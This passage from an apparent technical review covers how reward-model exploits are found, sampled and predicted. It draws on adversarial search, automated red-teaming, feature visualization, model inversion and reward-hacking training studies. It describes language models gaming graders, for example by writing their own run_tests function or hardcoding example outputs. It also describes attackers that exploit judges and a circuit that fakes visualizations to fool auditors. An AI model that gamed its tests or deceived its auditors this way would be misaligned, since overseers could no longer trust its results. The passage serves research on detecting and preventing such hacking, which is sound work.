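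The table also shows that a better search helped, but checking answers throughout training helped more. Retraining on the Hacker's answers instead of Adv-RM's lowered code gaming by 4.1 percentage points, and using the Auditor during training lowered it by another 13.9. For sycophancy, the reductions were 4.5 and 6.7 points.

The researchers knew all three kinds of exploit in advance and had a measure for each, so the experiments don't show that the Hacker can discover unexpected kinds. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when an Auditor was trained on code gaming and tested on another kind of exploit, or the reverse. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, and it can miss mistakes that come from the preference data.

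### What random draws miss

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* found that optimized gibberish outscored good reference answers on a leading reward model, while random token strings scored low. Anyone who had only sampled strings uniformly would have concluded that this reward model handles gibberish well, which is true for nearly all gibberish. But 1,000 low-scoring random strings only show that the share of high-scoring ones is below about 0.3%. A search has to find only one of the roughly 10^467 high-scoring 100-token answers that could still exist under that limit.

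This is an argument against blind sampling, which doesn't use the scores to decide where to look. Gradient Wang-Landau, parallel tempering and twisted sequential Monte Carlo all use the scores, and an adversarial search could supply starting points for their chains. None of the studies in this section compared a score-guided sampler with an adversarial search on the same reward model and budget, so they don't show which would find more.

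The nearest thing to a direct test concerns rubrics. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, the search takes place while a language model is still writing the grading checklist, before any training:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, it correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says that Paris is in Asia.
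2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric, and the revision counts only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds per rubric. On nine sets of answer pairs, the original rubrics ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly on average, and the final ones 77.1%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defects.

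The gap between 72.8% and 77.1% suggests that accepted answers are much more useful when an attacker has tried to make them bad. However, the weaker version also left out the judge's confirmation, which may explain part of the gap. It also used at most seven answers, which were not a random sample of what the rubric accepts. Even a random sample of seven would have a 70% chance of missing a flaw that affects one in 20 accepted answers, so a search is most valuable when the sample is this small.

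Yang and colleagues also trained three small language models on rubrics from several methods, and their repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They note that a mistake by the judge can end up in the rubric.

### One trick many times

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared plain sampling with search as ways to find questions that make a chatbot give offensive replies, as judged by a classifier. The target was the chatbot, not a reward model. Of 500,000 questions sampled from a language model, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. For an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, more than 40% of questions did, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

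That result used the weakest KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers. None of the main methods was best on both variety and success, as expected if the penalty moves the attacker along a scale between sampling and optimization.

Like the trained generators described earlier, an attacker can converge on one exploit and drop another that scores just as high. Without a KL penalty, producing both doesn't increase the reward, and whichever happens to be more common early in training gets more updates and becomes more common still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies often collapse onto a few of many equally rewarding solutions, and that researchers have documented this in several domains.

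Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how attacks narrowed during training. The attacker tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot that was also learning to refuse. In three runs of 24 updates, the average distance between attacks with the same goal fell to 61–63% of its starting value, while the success rate against the original chatbot rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Variety didn't fall steadily, and in two runs it rose at first. Stopping an attacker early might therefore reveal more kinds of failure, though fewer failures in total.

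Ordinary policies can collapse in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behavior, describes a GPT model trained at OpenAI to produce text with positive sentiment. The model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. An attacker that repeats one trick may therefore imitate a policy fairly well, but the two may settle on different tricks.

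### Rates and reachability

The 3.7% from plain sampling estimates how often questions from a known source cause offensive replies. The attacker's 40% success rate applies only to the questions it had learned to write. Similarly, Adv-RM's 99% success rate doesn't mean that 99% of accepted answers are bad.

Importance sampling can sometimes estimate how often the untrained policy would write an exploit, because the attacker is usually a language model whose probabilities are available. But if the attacker writes an answer with log-probability −60 and the untrained policy would write it with log-probability −180, the answer's weight is e⁻¹²⁰, so it adds practically nothing to the estimate. The estimate will usually be too low, because it leaves out every kind of exploit that the attacker has stopped writing.

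The same numbers can help a developer judge whether a policy could ever reach an input that was found, which is the question behind the dispute over unrealistic inputs. At β = 0.1, an answer 120 nats less likely than ordinary ones would have to outscore them by more than 12 points to become as common, unless a great many similar answers share its high score. The developer can run this calculation for each input before trying to fix the flaw it exposes.

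The training results suggest that many of the answers Adv-RM finds matter, because retraining on them would hardly have delayed hacking if policies never produced similar answers. Beigi and colleagues also varied the Hacker's KL penalty. The weakest penalty they tried, 0.05, led to the most sycophancy and code gaming in the final policy, at 39.6% and 22.8%, compared with 36.4% and 18.4% at 0.1. The differences are small, but they suggest that letting the Hacker give stranger answers did not make the search more useful.

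### Rewarding variety

Search methods can also reward variety directly. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) includes a diversity term in the attacker's reward, and without it the attacker converged on a very narrow set of prompts. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues first have a language model propose many different goals, each with its own test of success. They then train the attacker to reach those goals, with more reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods and still highly effective.

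One method Perez and colleagues tested used a tilted sample for the same purpose. They drew questions from the original 500,000 with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0. They then showed the drawn questions to a language model, five at a time, as examples and asked for more. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the originals and were about as varied.

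Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, keeps an archive with a slot for each kind of attack. It repeatedly alters prompts from the archive, and a new version replaces the one in its slot if it works better. The archive prevents one successful trick from crowding out the rest, but the search still depends on a scorer. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had used a reward model that estimated how likely the chatbot's response was to be unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the reward model classified safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to fool.

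A search for reward hacks is meant to fool the target reward model, but it could also fool the check that labels answers as bad, such as the second reward model in Adv-RM or the judge in RubricArmor. The search would then return good answers that deserve their high scores, and retraining on them would teach the reward model to penalize good answers. People should therefore read a random sample of the results before anyone trains on them.

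A search can also seem to find more variety than it does. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that fills an archive with programming puzzles requiring different combinations of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labeled the skills each one required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the second included those skills in its labels. Most of the archive was mislabeled until the researchers hid the comments from the labeler.

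Even an accurate archive doesn't show how much is missing, because it can only record the kinds of failure that someone defined in advance. The Good-Turing estimate of unseen kinds can't reliably measure what is missing either. It assumes random draws, and a search that avoids repeating itself will find many kinds only once, even when few remain to be found.

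## What do feature visualization and model inversion add?

The searches described so far were designed to find undeserved scores. Researchers developed feature visualization to learn what parts of a network respond to, and model inversion to show that a trained network can leak its training data. Both methods construct inputs that produce a chosen output, so they can also construct inputs that a reward model would approve. The experiments below all use images, so any conclusions about text rest partly on argument.

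### Following the gradient

Feature visualization usually starts with random noise and changes the image step by step to increase f, the output of a chosen unit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the formula for one step:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size. Each entry of the gradient ∂f/∂x shows how much f would rise if the corresponding number in the image increased slightly. The unit can be anywhere in the network, including the final output.

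Without further constraints, this produces an image full of noise that the unit still responds to strongly, partly because many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers, and changing any one of them by 0.1 raises the output by only 0.0001. If the effects add up, changing all of them raises the output by 15, even if no recognizable object appears.

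*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes three main ways to get more natural images. The search can penalize sharp differences between neighboring pixels, require the image to keep its effect when shifted, rotated or resized, or favor images that are likely under a model of real data. The paper places these on a scale from no constraint, which gives adversarial examples, to choosing among real photographs. The images look best with a strong prior, but it is then unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

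Feature visualization also shows why one optimized image is not enough to tell what a unit detects. The image for one unit showed eyes and the curved top of a dog's head, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects dog heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded them for being different, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and color like dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. A reward model's highest-scoring answer could mislead in the same way, by showing only one of the things that raise the score.

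With a learned prior, the search maximizes f(x) + β log p(x). If f is a reward model's score, the solution is the most likely input under the tilted distribution. ReQueST also searches for this kind of input when it generates high-reward queries. But the most likely input can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

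*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a milder case, in a model that predicts brain activity. Several runs targeted a brain region that responds to faces. They consistently produced something face-like, but the run with the highest activation did not produce the clearest face. The paper recommends looking at the results of many runs instead of automatically picking the top one.

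### Fooling images

The classic demonstration of unconstrained search is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The paper mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the most confidently classified image for each class. For each of the ten digits, the algorithm took under 50 generations to find images that looked like static but that a digit classifier labeled as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

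AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was about 22%, although its confidence reached at least 99% for 45 classes. Images built from regular patterns fooled it much more effectively, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the patterned images contained something characteristic of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated a pattern, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. This suggests that the network mostly adds up local details and gives little weight to how they fit together, much like the sentiment classifier that gave high scores to lists of positive words.

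The researchers also tried to make the networks resist fooling images by adding them to the training data as a separate class. This failed for digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but evolutionary search still produced new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. It worked better for AlexNet, where adding 9,000 fooling images cut the network's median confidence in new ones from 88% to 12%.

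However, the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures in the new class. People had bred these pictures on a website that used the same kind of pattern generator, so the network had apparently learned to recognize the generator's style. A reward model that resists an attack after retraining may also have learned to recognize the style of the attack's generator. A developer could check by testing the model on bad answers from a different generator and on good answers from the same one.

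### From one image to a sample

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turned feature visualization into something close to MCMC. Their update rule has three parts:

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log P(c|x)/∂x + noise

The first part moves the image towards more realistic ones, and the second raises the classifier's confidence in class c. The noise has standard deviation ε₃ and keeps the search from settling on one image. Fooling images correspond to ε₁ = 0, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0.

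Nobody can calculate p(x) for photographs, but the rule needs only the gradient of log p(x). A network that learns to remove noise from images can estimate this gradient, because its changes to an image point towards more likely images. The researchers got the best results when they applied the rule to the inputs of an image generator instead of to pixels.

With equal multipliers and the right amount of noise, this is Langevin sampling, a type of MCMC that uses gradients. It draws approximately from p(x) · P(c|x), the tilted distribution with log P(c|x) as the score and β = 1. A correct Langevin step with multiplier ε needs noise with variance 2ε. The best images came from ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷, which is far too little for either multiplier. The method also leaves out the step that accepts or rejects each change. In practice it is therefore much closer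 to optimization than to sampling, and the proportions of different images in its output mean little.

The variety of images is still useful. An earlier version without a learned prior tended to produce the same composition from different starting points. The new method produced many kinds of image that activate a unit other researchers had called a face detector, including human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house. The equivalent for a reward model would be a list of the kinds of answer that activate the same internal feature. This would help with coverage even if it can't show how common each kind is.

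### Are the pictures reliable?

A network's owner can fake its visualizations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that distinguishes natural photographs from images being optimized for a visualization. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs still does so with this circuit added, but it responds to something else during optimization, so its visualization can show a donut or the Mona Lisa. Adding the circuit to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside auditor who relied on visualizations could therefore be completely wrong about what the network responds to.

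Visualizations of ordinary networks are also questionable. Geirhos and colleagues compared how a network processes photographs of a class with how it processes a visualization of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the processing was about as different as it was for photographs of unrelated classes. It became more similar only in the last third. A visualization can therefore produce the right output through different intermediate processing than natural images do.

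They also prove a limit on what extreme inputs can reveal. If someone knows only a function's highest and lowest outputs and the inputs that produce them, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error for any other input is the midpoint. For a reward model with scores between −10 and 10, that means predicting 0 for every other answer, with a possible error of 10 points. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't improve the guarantee.

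This result is about the worst case, and real networks may be more predictable. The highest-scoring input also matters more for reward hacking than for explaining a network, because an ideal policy trained without a KL penalty would produce only that input. But a real policy may never find it, and with a KL penalty, lower-scoring inputs also matter.

Experiments with people give a better idea of how much visualizations help in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing images optimized for the unit, and 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs that activate it.

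*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether optimized images help people predict how a change to a photograph affects a unit's activation. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which would activate the unit more. Their accuracy was 68% with optimized images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. The optimized images helped a little, but no more than real photographs did.

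Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the design that the first of these experiments and later studies used. Participants usually saw images that barely activate the unit as well as images that strongly activate it, so they could answer by elimination. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. The 82% and 92% therefore probably overstate participants' understanding. The advantage of natural images seems real, though, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when participants saw only a single strongly activating image and so could not answer by elimination. Accuracy was then 73% with a natural image and 65% with an optimized one.

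Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click on the part of a new photograph that would activate a feature, or to describe the feature in words. Participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the results don't show how much the optimized image contributed. People's confidence in their descriptions was a poor guide to how well they could locate a feature. They were most confident describing DINOv2's features (3.68 on a five-point scale), but DINOv2 scored lowest of the six models on the clicking test, at 71, compared with 86 for the best model and 50 for guessing.

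### The equivalent for a text reward model

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text because tokens are discrete and can't be changed in small steps. Researchers can search over whole tokens instead, but the resulting text has mostly been ungrammatical so far. A more promising alternative is to find real answers that activate the reward model's internal features.

Single units are often poor candidates, like the one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for a single thing. For most of their models, the autoencoder had 7,680 features and used 38 at a time.

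In a reward model, this approach has an advantage that most networks lack. The last layer usually computes the score as r = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations just before it and w is a list of weights. If an autoencoder rewrites h as a constant plus Σ aᵢdᵢ, where aᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its direction, then:

r ≈ constant + Σ aᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Each feature therefore adds its activity times w·d to the score, so a feature with activity 3 and w·d = 0.4 adds 1.2 points. A developer could draw answers from the untrained policy, list the features that add the most points to the accepted answers, and read the answers in which each feature is active. If a feature turns out to track apologies, the developer could add and remove apologies to test whether they raise the score. The sum of these points omits only what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but it doesn't show what in the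 text activated a feature.

Naming a feature is the least reliable step. Researchers often show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether a description fits. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this doesn't test whether the description fits weaker activations, or whether every input that matches the description activates the unit. It recommends measuring the correlation between description and activation across all inputs. This matters for reward hacking because a feature that looks like "apology" in the ten answers that activate it most may also be weakly active in any polite sentence, and those small bonuses could add up to more reward than actual apologies do.

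A feature's strongest activation is also a poor guide to when the feature is usually active. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualized features in a model that generates images over many steps. One feature produced clear human figures at two of the three steps where it was most often active, and a plain image resembling the prior at the third. Of those three steps, the one where the feature was active least often had the strongest activation, 6.7.

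### Recovering training data

Researchers first studied model inversion as a privacy risk. If a hospital published a classifier but kept its patients' data secret, an attacker might try to reconstruct the data from the classifier. The first studies, by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues in 2014 and 2015, showed that trained models could leak genomic, demographic and facial information. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that these attacks worked on simple models when the attacker already knew part of the input. Later attackers tried gradient ascent without knowing any of the input, but it failed on deep image classifiers because the results did not look like natural images.

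The solution was again a learned prior. Suppose the classifier recognizes 1,000 people and the attacker has no photographs of them. The attacker can train an image generator on public photographs of other people, then search for generator inputs that produce a face the classifier identifies as the person being targeted. *On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation* (2023) credits a 2020 method of this kind as the first to work on deep networks. The 2020 method requires a new search for each face.

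Wang and colleagues sample instead. If z is the generator's input, G(z) the resulting image and P(y|G(z)) the classifier's probability for person y, their target is:

q(z) ∝ p(z) · P(y|G(z))^(1/γ)

This is the tilted distribution again, with log P(y|G(z)) as the score and γ in place of β. An image the classifier is certain about gets twice the weight of an equally likely one it gives 50% confidence at γ = 1, and 1,024 times the weight at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0, only the image with the highest confidence remains. The researchers trained a normalizing flow, a kind of generator whose probabilities are easy to calculate, to draw from this distribution. They also tried a simpler Gaussian distribution.

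They tested the method on photographs of celebrities. A second classifier judged whether each image showed the right person, and a diversity score measured how much of the variation among that person's real photographs the samples covered. The Gaussian version gave these results with the better of two image generators:

| Method | Right person | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, one face at a time | 7% | 0.52 |
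| γ = 0 | 57% | 0.60 |
| γ = 0.001 | 56% | 0.61 |
| γ = 0.1 | 23% | 0.70 |

Raising γ to 0.1 made the samples more varied but less accurate, as the formula predicts. The result for γ = 0 is odd, since in theory all the samples should then be the same image. Perhaps training stopped before the samples collapsed to one image, or the diversity score is too high for similar images.

For text, the natural generator is a language model. Wang and colleagues train their generator G to maximize the average of log P(y|G(z)) minus γ times the KL divergence from the prior. If we replace log P with a reward model's score and the prior with the untrained policy, this becomes the standard training objective with a KL penalty. Inverting a text reward model this way therefore means doing the training run that the developer wanted to learn about in advance. The resulting generator, like other trained generators,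 can also miss some kinds of accepted input.

### Generating inputs for an exact output

In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) use no prior. They specify the output probabilities they want and use two methods to generate images that produce them.

The first method starts from a random image and uses a standard root-finding algorithm to correct it repeatedly until the network's output is close to the target. The second works backwards through the network, one layer at a time. A layer that turns 784 pixels into 100 numbers, for example, leaves at least 684 independent directions in which the pixels can change without affecting those numbers. The method finds one input that gives the required result, then adds a random combination of these directions.

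The researchers tested both methods on digit classifiers, including two vision transformers with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. In the published examples, the classifier assigns every generated image at least 90% probability for the target digit and at most 10% for any other. The images look a little like digits when the classifier has a single layer, but like random noise when it has two or more layers or is a transformer.

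Newer, more accurate networks still accept noise as digits. The study gives less evidence about what share of accepted images is noise. The backward method misses some inputs that produce the chosen output, although Pattichis and colleagues write that it generates all of them. Adding the same constant to every number entering the last step leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the method uses only one such constant. The random combinations also don't follow any chosen reference distribution, so the proportions in the sample have no clear meaning.

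The last layer of a reward model might turn 4,096 activations into one score, so the activations can vary in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. This makes it easy to find activations with any given score. But most of those activations probably don't correspond to any text, so the hard part is finding an answer that produces them and that a policy could write.

### When another classifier is the judge

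Studies of model inversion usually check reconstructed faces with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the one under attack. They count the attack as a success if the second classifier also assigns the face to the target person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can be badly wrong.

Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images, compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. When tested on real photographs, Gemini correctly matched 93.8% of those showing the same person and wrongly matched 4.4% of those showing different people. For one attack, the second classifier counted 91.4% of reconstructions as successes, but Gemini counted only 28.4%. For another, which used a generator trained on faces from artworks, the figures were 72.5% and 1.6%. That 1.6% is below the 4.4% of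 different people Gemini wrongly matched, so perhaps none of those reconstructions succeeded.

Across 27 combinations of attack, classifier and data, the second classifier accepted up to 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. Wang and colleagues also used a second classifier, so their accuracy figures may be too high.

A control experiment rules out the explanation that the second classifier is bad at recognizing faces. Ho and colleagues gave it photographs of strangers, each paired with the name of a randomly chosen target, and it accepted only 0.9% of them. It accepted 89.0% of the failed reconstructions. The classifier is therefore highly reliable on ordinary photographs but nearly useless for checking images optimized against a similar network.

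The correction formula for an imperfect judge can't fix this, because it relies on the judge accepting good reconstructions much more often than bad ones. In the attack with the 91.4% success rate, the second classifier accepted 94.6% of the good reconstructions and 90.1% of the bad ones.

Images that fool one network seem more likely to fool a second if the two networks have more in common. In the 2014 experiments with fooling images, a second AlexNet, trained in the same way from a different random start, gave the same label to about 64% of images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, the figure was 17% to 21%. But when an evolutionary search maximized the average confidence of three different networks, it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

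Checking samples from a reward model with a second one trained on the same human comparisons is equivalent to using Ho and colleagues' second classifier. The second model may reliably reject ordinary bad answers and still approve most of the bad answers that a search has selected for high scores.

Failed reconstructions, which are faces that the classifier accepts but that don't look like the target, are useful for examining the classifier, even though an attacker who wants private photographs has no use for them. Each one is a wrongly accepted input, and it is much more plausible than static because the generator produces realistic faces.

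### Could either method give a rate?

Feature visualization can show what raises a score, such as stitching on a white background, and a developer can then look for the same cue in ordinary inputs. It can't estimate how common wrongly accepted inputs are, because the search keeps only the highest-scoring inputs it finds.

Variational inversion comes closer because it shows what typical accepted inputs look like under a given generator. Its probabilities are available, so importance sampling could estimate how often the classifier would accept the generator's ordinary output. With labels from people, it could also estimate how often the classifier would do so wrongly.

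Wang and colleagues did not calculate such a rate. It would be too low if the flow had missed a kind of accepted image, and it would apply to the faces the generator produces rather than those a security camera records.

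## Do the samples predict what a policy will exploit?

A developer with a list of wrongly accepted inputs still needs to know which ones training will make common. The tilted distribution is the obvious prediction because it is the optimal policy under a KL penalty. A real training run can miss an exploit that the tilted distribution includes, but it can also make an exploit much more common than that distribution predicts.

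### How fast a rare exploit grows

Imagine a training algorithm that could update on every possible answer at once. In the simplest version, each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(ηr), where r is its score and η is a step size, then rescales the results to add up to one. After t steps without a KL penalty, the policy is exactly the tilted distribution with β = 1/(ηt), so stopping early is equivalent to choosing a larger β. If an exploit outscores everything else by a fixed amount, the logarithm of its odds rises by the same amount, k, at every step. Starting from probability p, it reaches 50% after this many steps:

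steps = log((1 − p)/p) / k

An experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) can be used to check this formula. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to write stories about an ancient forest, and gave extra reward to stories containing a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run rewarded a different word, and each step used 128 stories. The predictions in the table use k = 0.227, the value that best fits the "forgotten" and "midnight" runs.

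| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Expected number per batch | Predicted steps to 50% | Actual steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 24 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 25 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | 28 | over 100 |

The formula works for the two common words, but the rarer ones took about two to four times as long as predicted. The likely reason is limited exploration, since at first only about one batch in five contains "Tuesday". Some of the delay may also come from the model having to change its plots to include "Tuesday", which fits badly into a forest story. The starting rates are also uncertain, since the three lowest exactly match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories.

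Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment supports this for rates down to about 0.16%. But a run of 100 steps produces only 12,800 stories, so it would almost certainly not include a word with a starting rate of one in a billion. The tilted distribution can therefore contain exploits that are too rare for any practical run to sample.

### Competition with the real task

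How fast an exploit spreads also depends on what else earns reward. Many algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, score each answer by subtracting the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This score determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. If a hack is the only one of 16 attempts to pass, its score is nearly 4, but if eight legitimate solutions also pass, its score is only about 0.9. The same hack gets about four times as much reinforcement on a problem the model can't otherwise solve. In effect, β differs between prompts and changes during training.

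Prime Intellect saw a similar pattern when it rewarded a model for using the word "silver" in short texts that also had to follow rules, such as avoiding commas. When the model got credit only for following every rule, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. This took 47 steps with a single easy rule that the model always followed, and 77 with partial credit for seven rules, where the model had room to improve. Adding a rule against the letter "v" made the real task harder and so encouraged the hack, even though "silver" breaks that rule. The differences between these runs are modest, so some may be noise.

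### One network for every prompt

The tilted distribution is defined separately for each prompt, but a real policy uses the same network for all of them, so an exploit learned on one prompt can spread to others.

In one set of experiments with coding problems, the grader ran a function named run_tests, and a model could get full marks by writing its own version of that function. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of its attempts. At that rate, a random sample of 300 attempts has a 76% chance of containing no example. Training generated 256 attempts per step, enough for about one example every four or five steps. The model discovered the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked about 79% of the evaluation problems, and on another 14% it gave a correct solution but still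 wrote its own tests.

The tilted distribution would not predict such a high rate of hacking on problems the model can already solve. A hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, so tilting preserves their ratio on each problem. If the untrained model solves a problem 10% of the time and hacks it 0.09% of the time, hacks should make up less than 1% of the answers with full marks after ideal training. If the untrained model never solves the problem, hacks are the only answers with full marks, and with a weak KL penalty they should make up most of its answers after training. The hack probably spread from hard problems like these to easier ones.

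*SimHack* describes another loophole where the mix of passing answers changed. The grader gave full marks to any program that passed the examples shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that passed only these examples were honest attempts with bugs, and clear hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate. This is plausibly because a hardcoded program passes every time, while a buggy one passes only by luck, so training reinforces hardcoding more consistently. Someone who sampled accepted answers before training and fixed only the most common failure would have missed the hardcoding.

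Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, offers a related explanation for why real policies depart from the ideal. With a pass/fail reward, the tilted distribution approaches an accepted-set sample as β falls, so passing answers keep their relative frequencies. A real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, so the trained policy differs from it. In a toy example with five possible answers, three of which pass, a balanced policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the passing answers in nearly the right proportions. A concentrated policy passes 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the probability. When β is below about 0.064, the training objective favors the concentrated policy, even though that policy is much further from the ideal.

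In practice, this pressure favors whatever the network can do most reliably, such as writing a fake test function, which works on every problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* adds that a KL penalty only counteracts mode collapse and must be carefully tuned to prevent it.

Exploits spread less easily when each one works on only a few problems. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but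 Qwen did so in less than 5%. A sample of what the grader accepts would be the same for both models, so it can't predict this difference.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

The largest study of timing is *SimHack* (October 2026), which covers 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. *SimHack* cites Prime Intellect for the view that an exploit's initial frequency helps predict its onset, but finds that initial frequency alone doesn't determine onset. One policy that hacked more often at the start took considerably longer to reach onset than another that hacked less. The two findings are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, while *SimHack* compares different policies and training recipes.

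The researchers therefore built a simulator that tracks behavior instead of network weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome. At each simulated step it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the log-odds of correct answers and hacks. If Δ is how far these log-odds have moved since the start of training, then, leaving out a smoothing term, the update is:

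Δ ← Δ + ρ(A·Δ + b)

Here ρ depends on the learning rate, and A and b depend on which outcomes in the batch earned reward. A strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and through b a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The simulator learns to set A and b from real training runs.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for eight training recipes with the larger model. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five runs of each recipe to predict five more was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies a lot between runs and five runs give a noisy median.

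Both methods had zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never took over there. Without that recipe, the errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

The order of the training problems strongly affected when hacking began. It began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems were left until late, when few correct solutions compete with hacks. Generating more answers per problem also made hacking begin earlier, because it makes rare hacks easier to discover. The researchers then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed problem orders. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later with these than with four simpler orders. They did not train on any hand-designed orders that the simulator had rejected, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from the simulator's selection rather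 than the designs themselves.

The simulator starts from sampled answers. For the main loophole, the researchers drew 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems from the untrained model. The simulator also needs reference runs on the same pool of problems, and someone must already know about the loophole and be able to detect it. A developer can therefore use the simulator to predict when a known exploit will probably take over, but not to find a new one.

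### Which biases of a judge get exploited?

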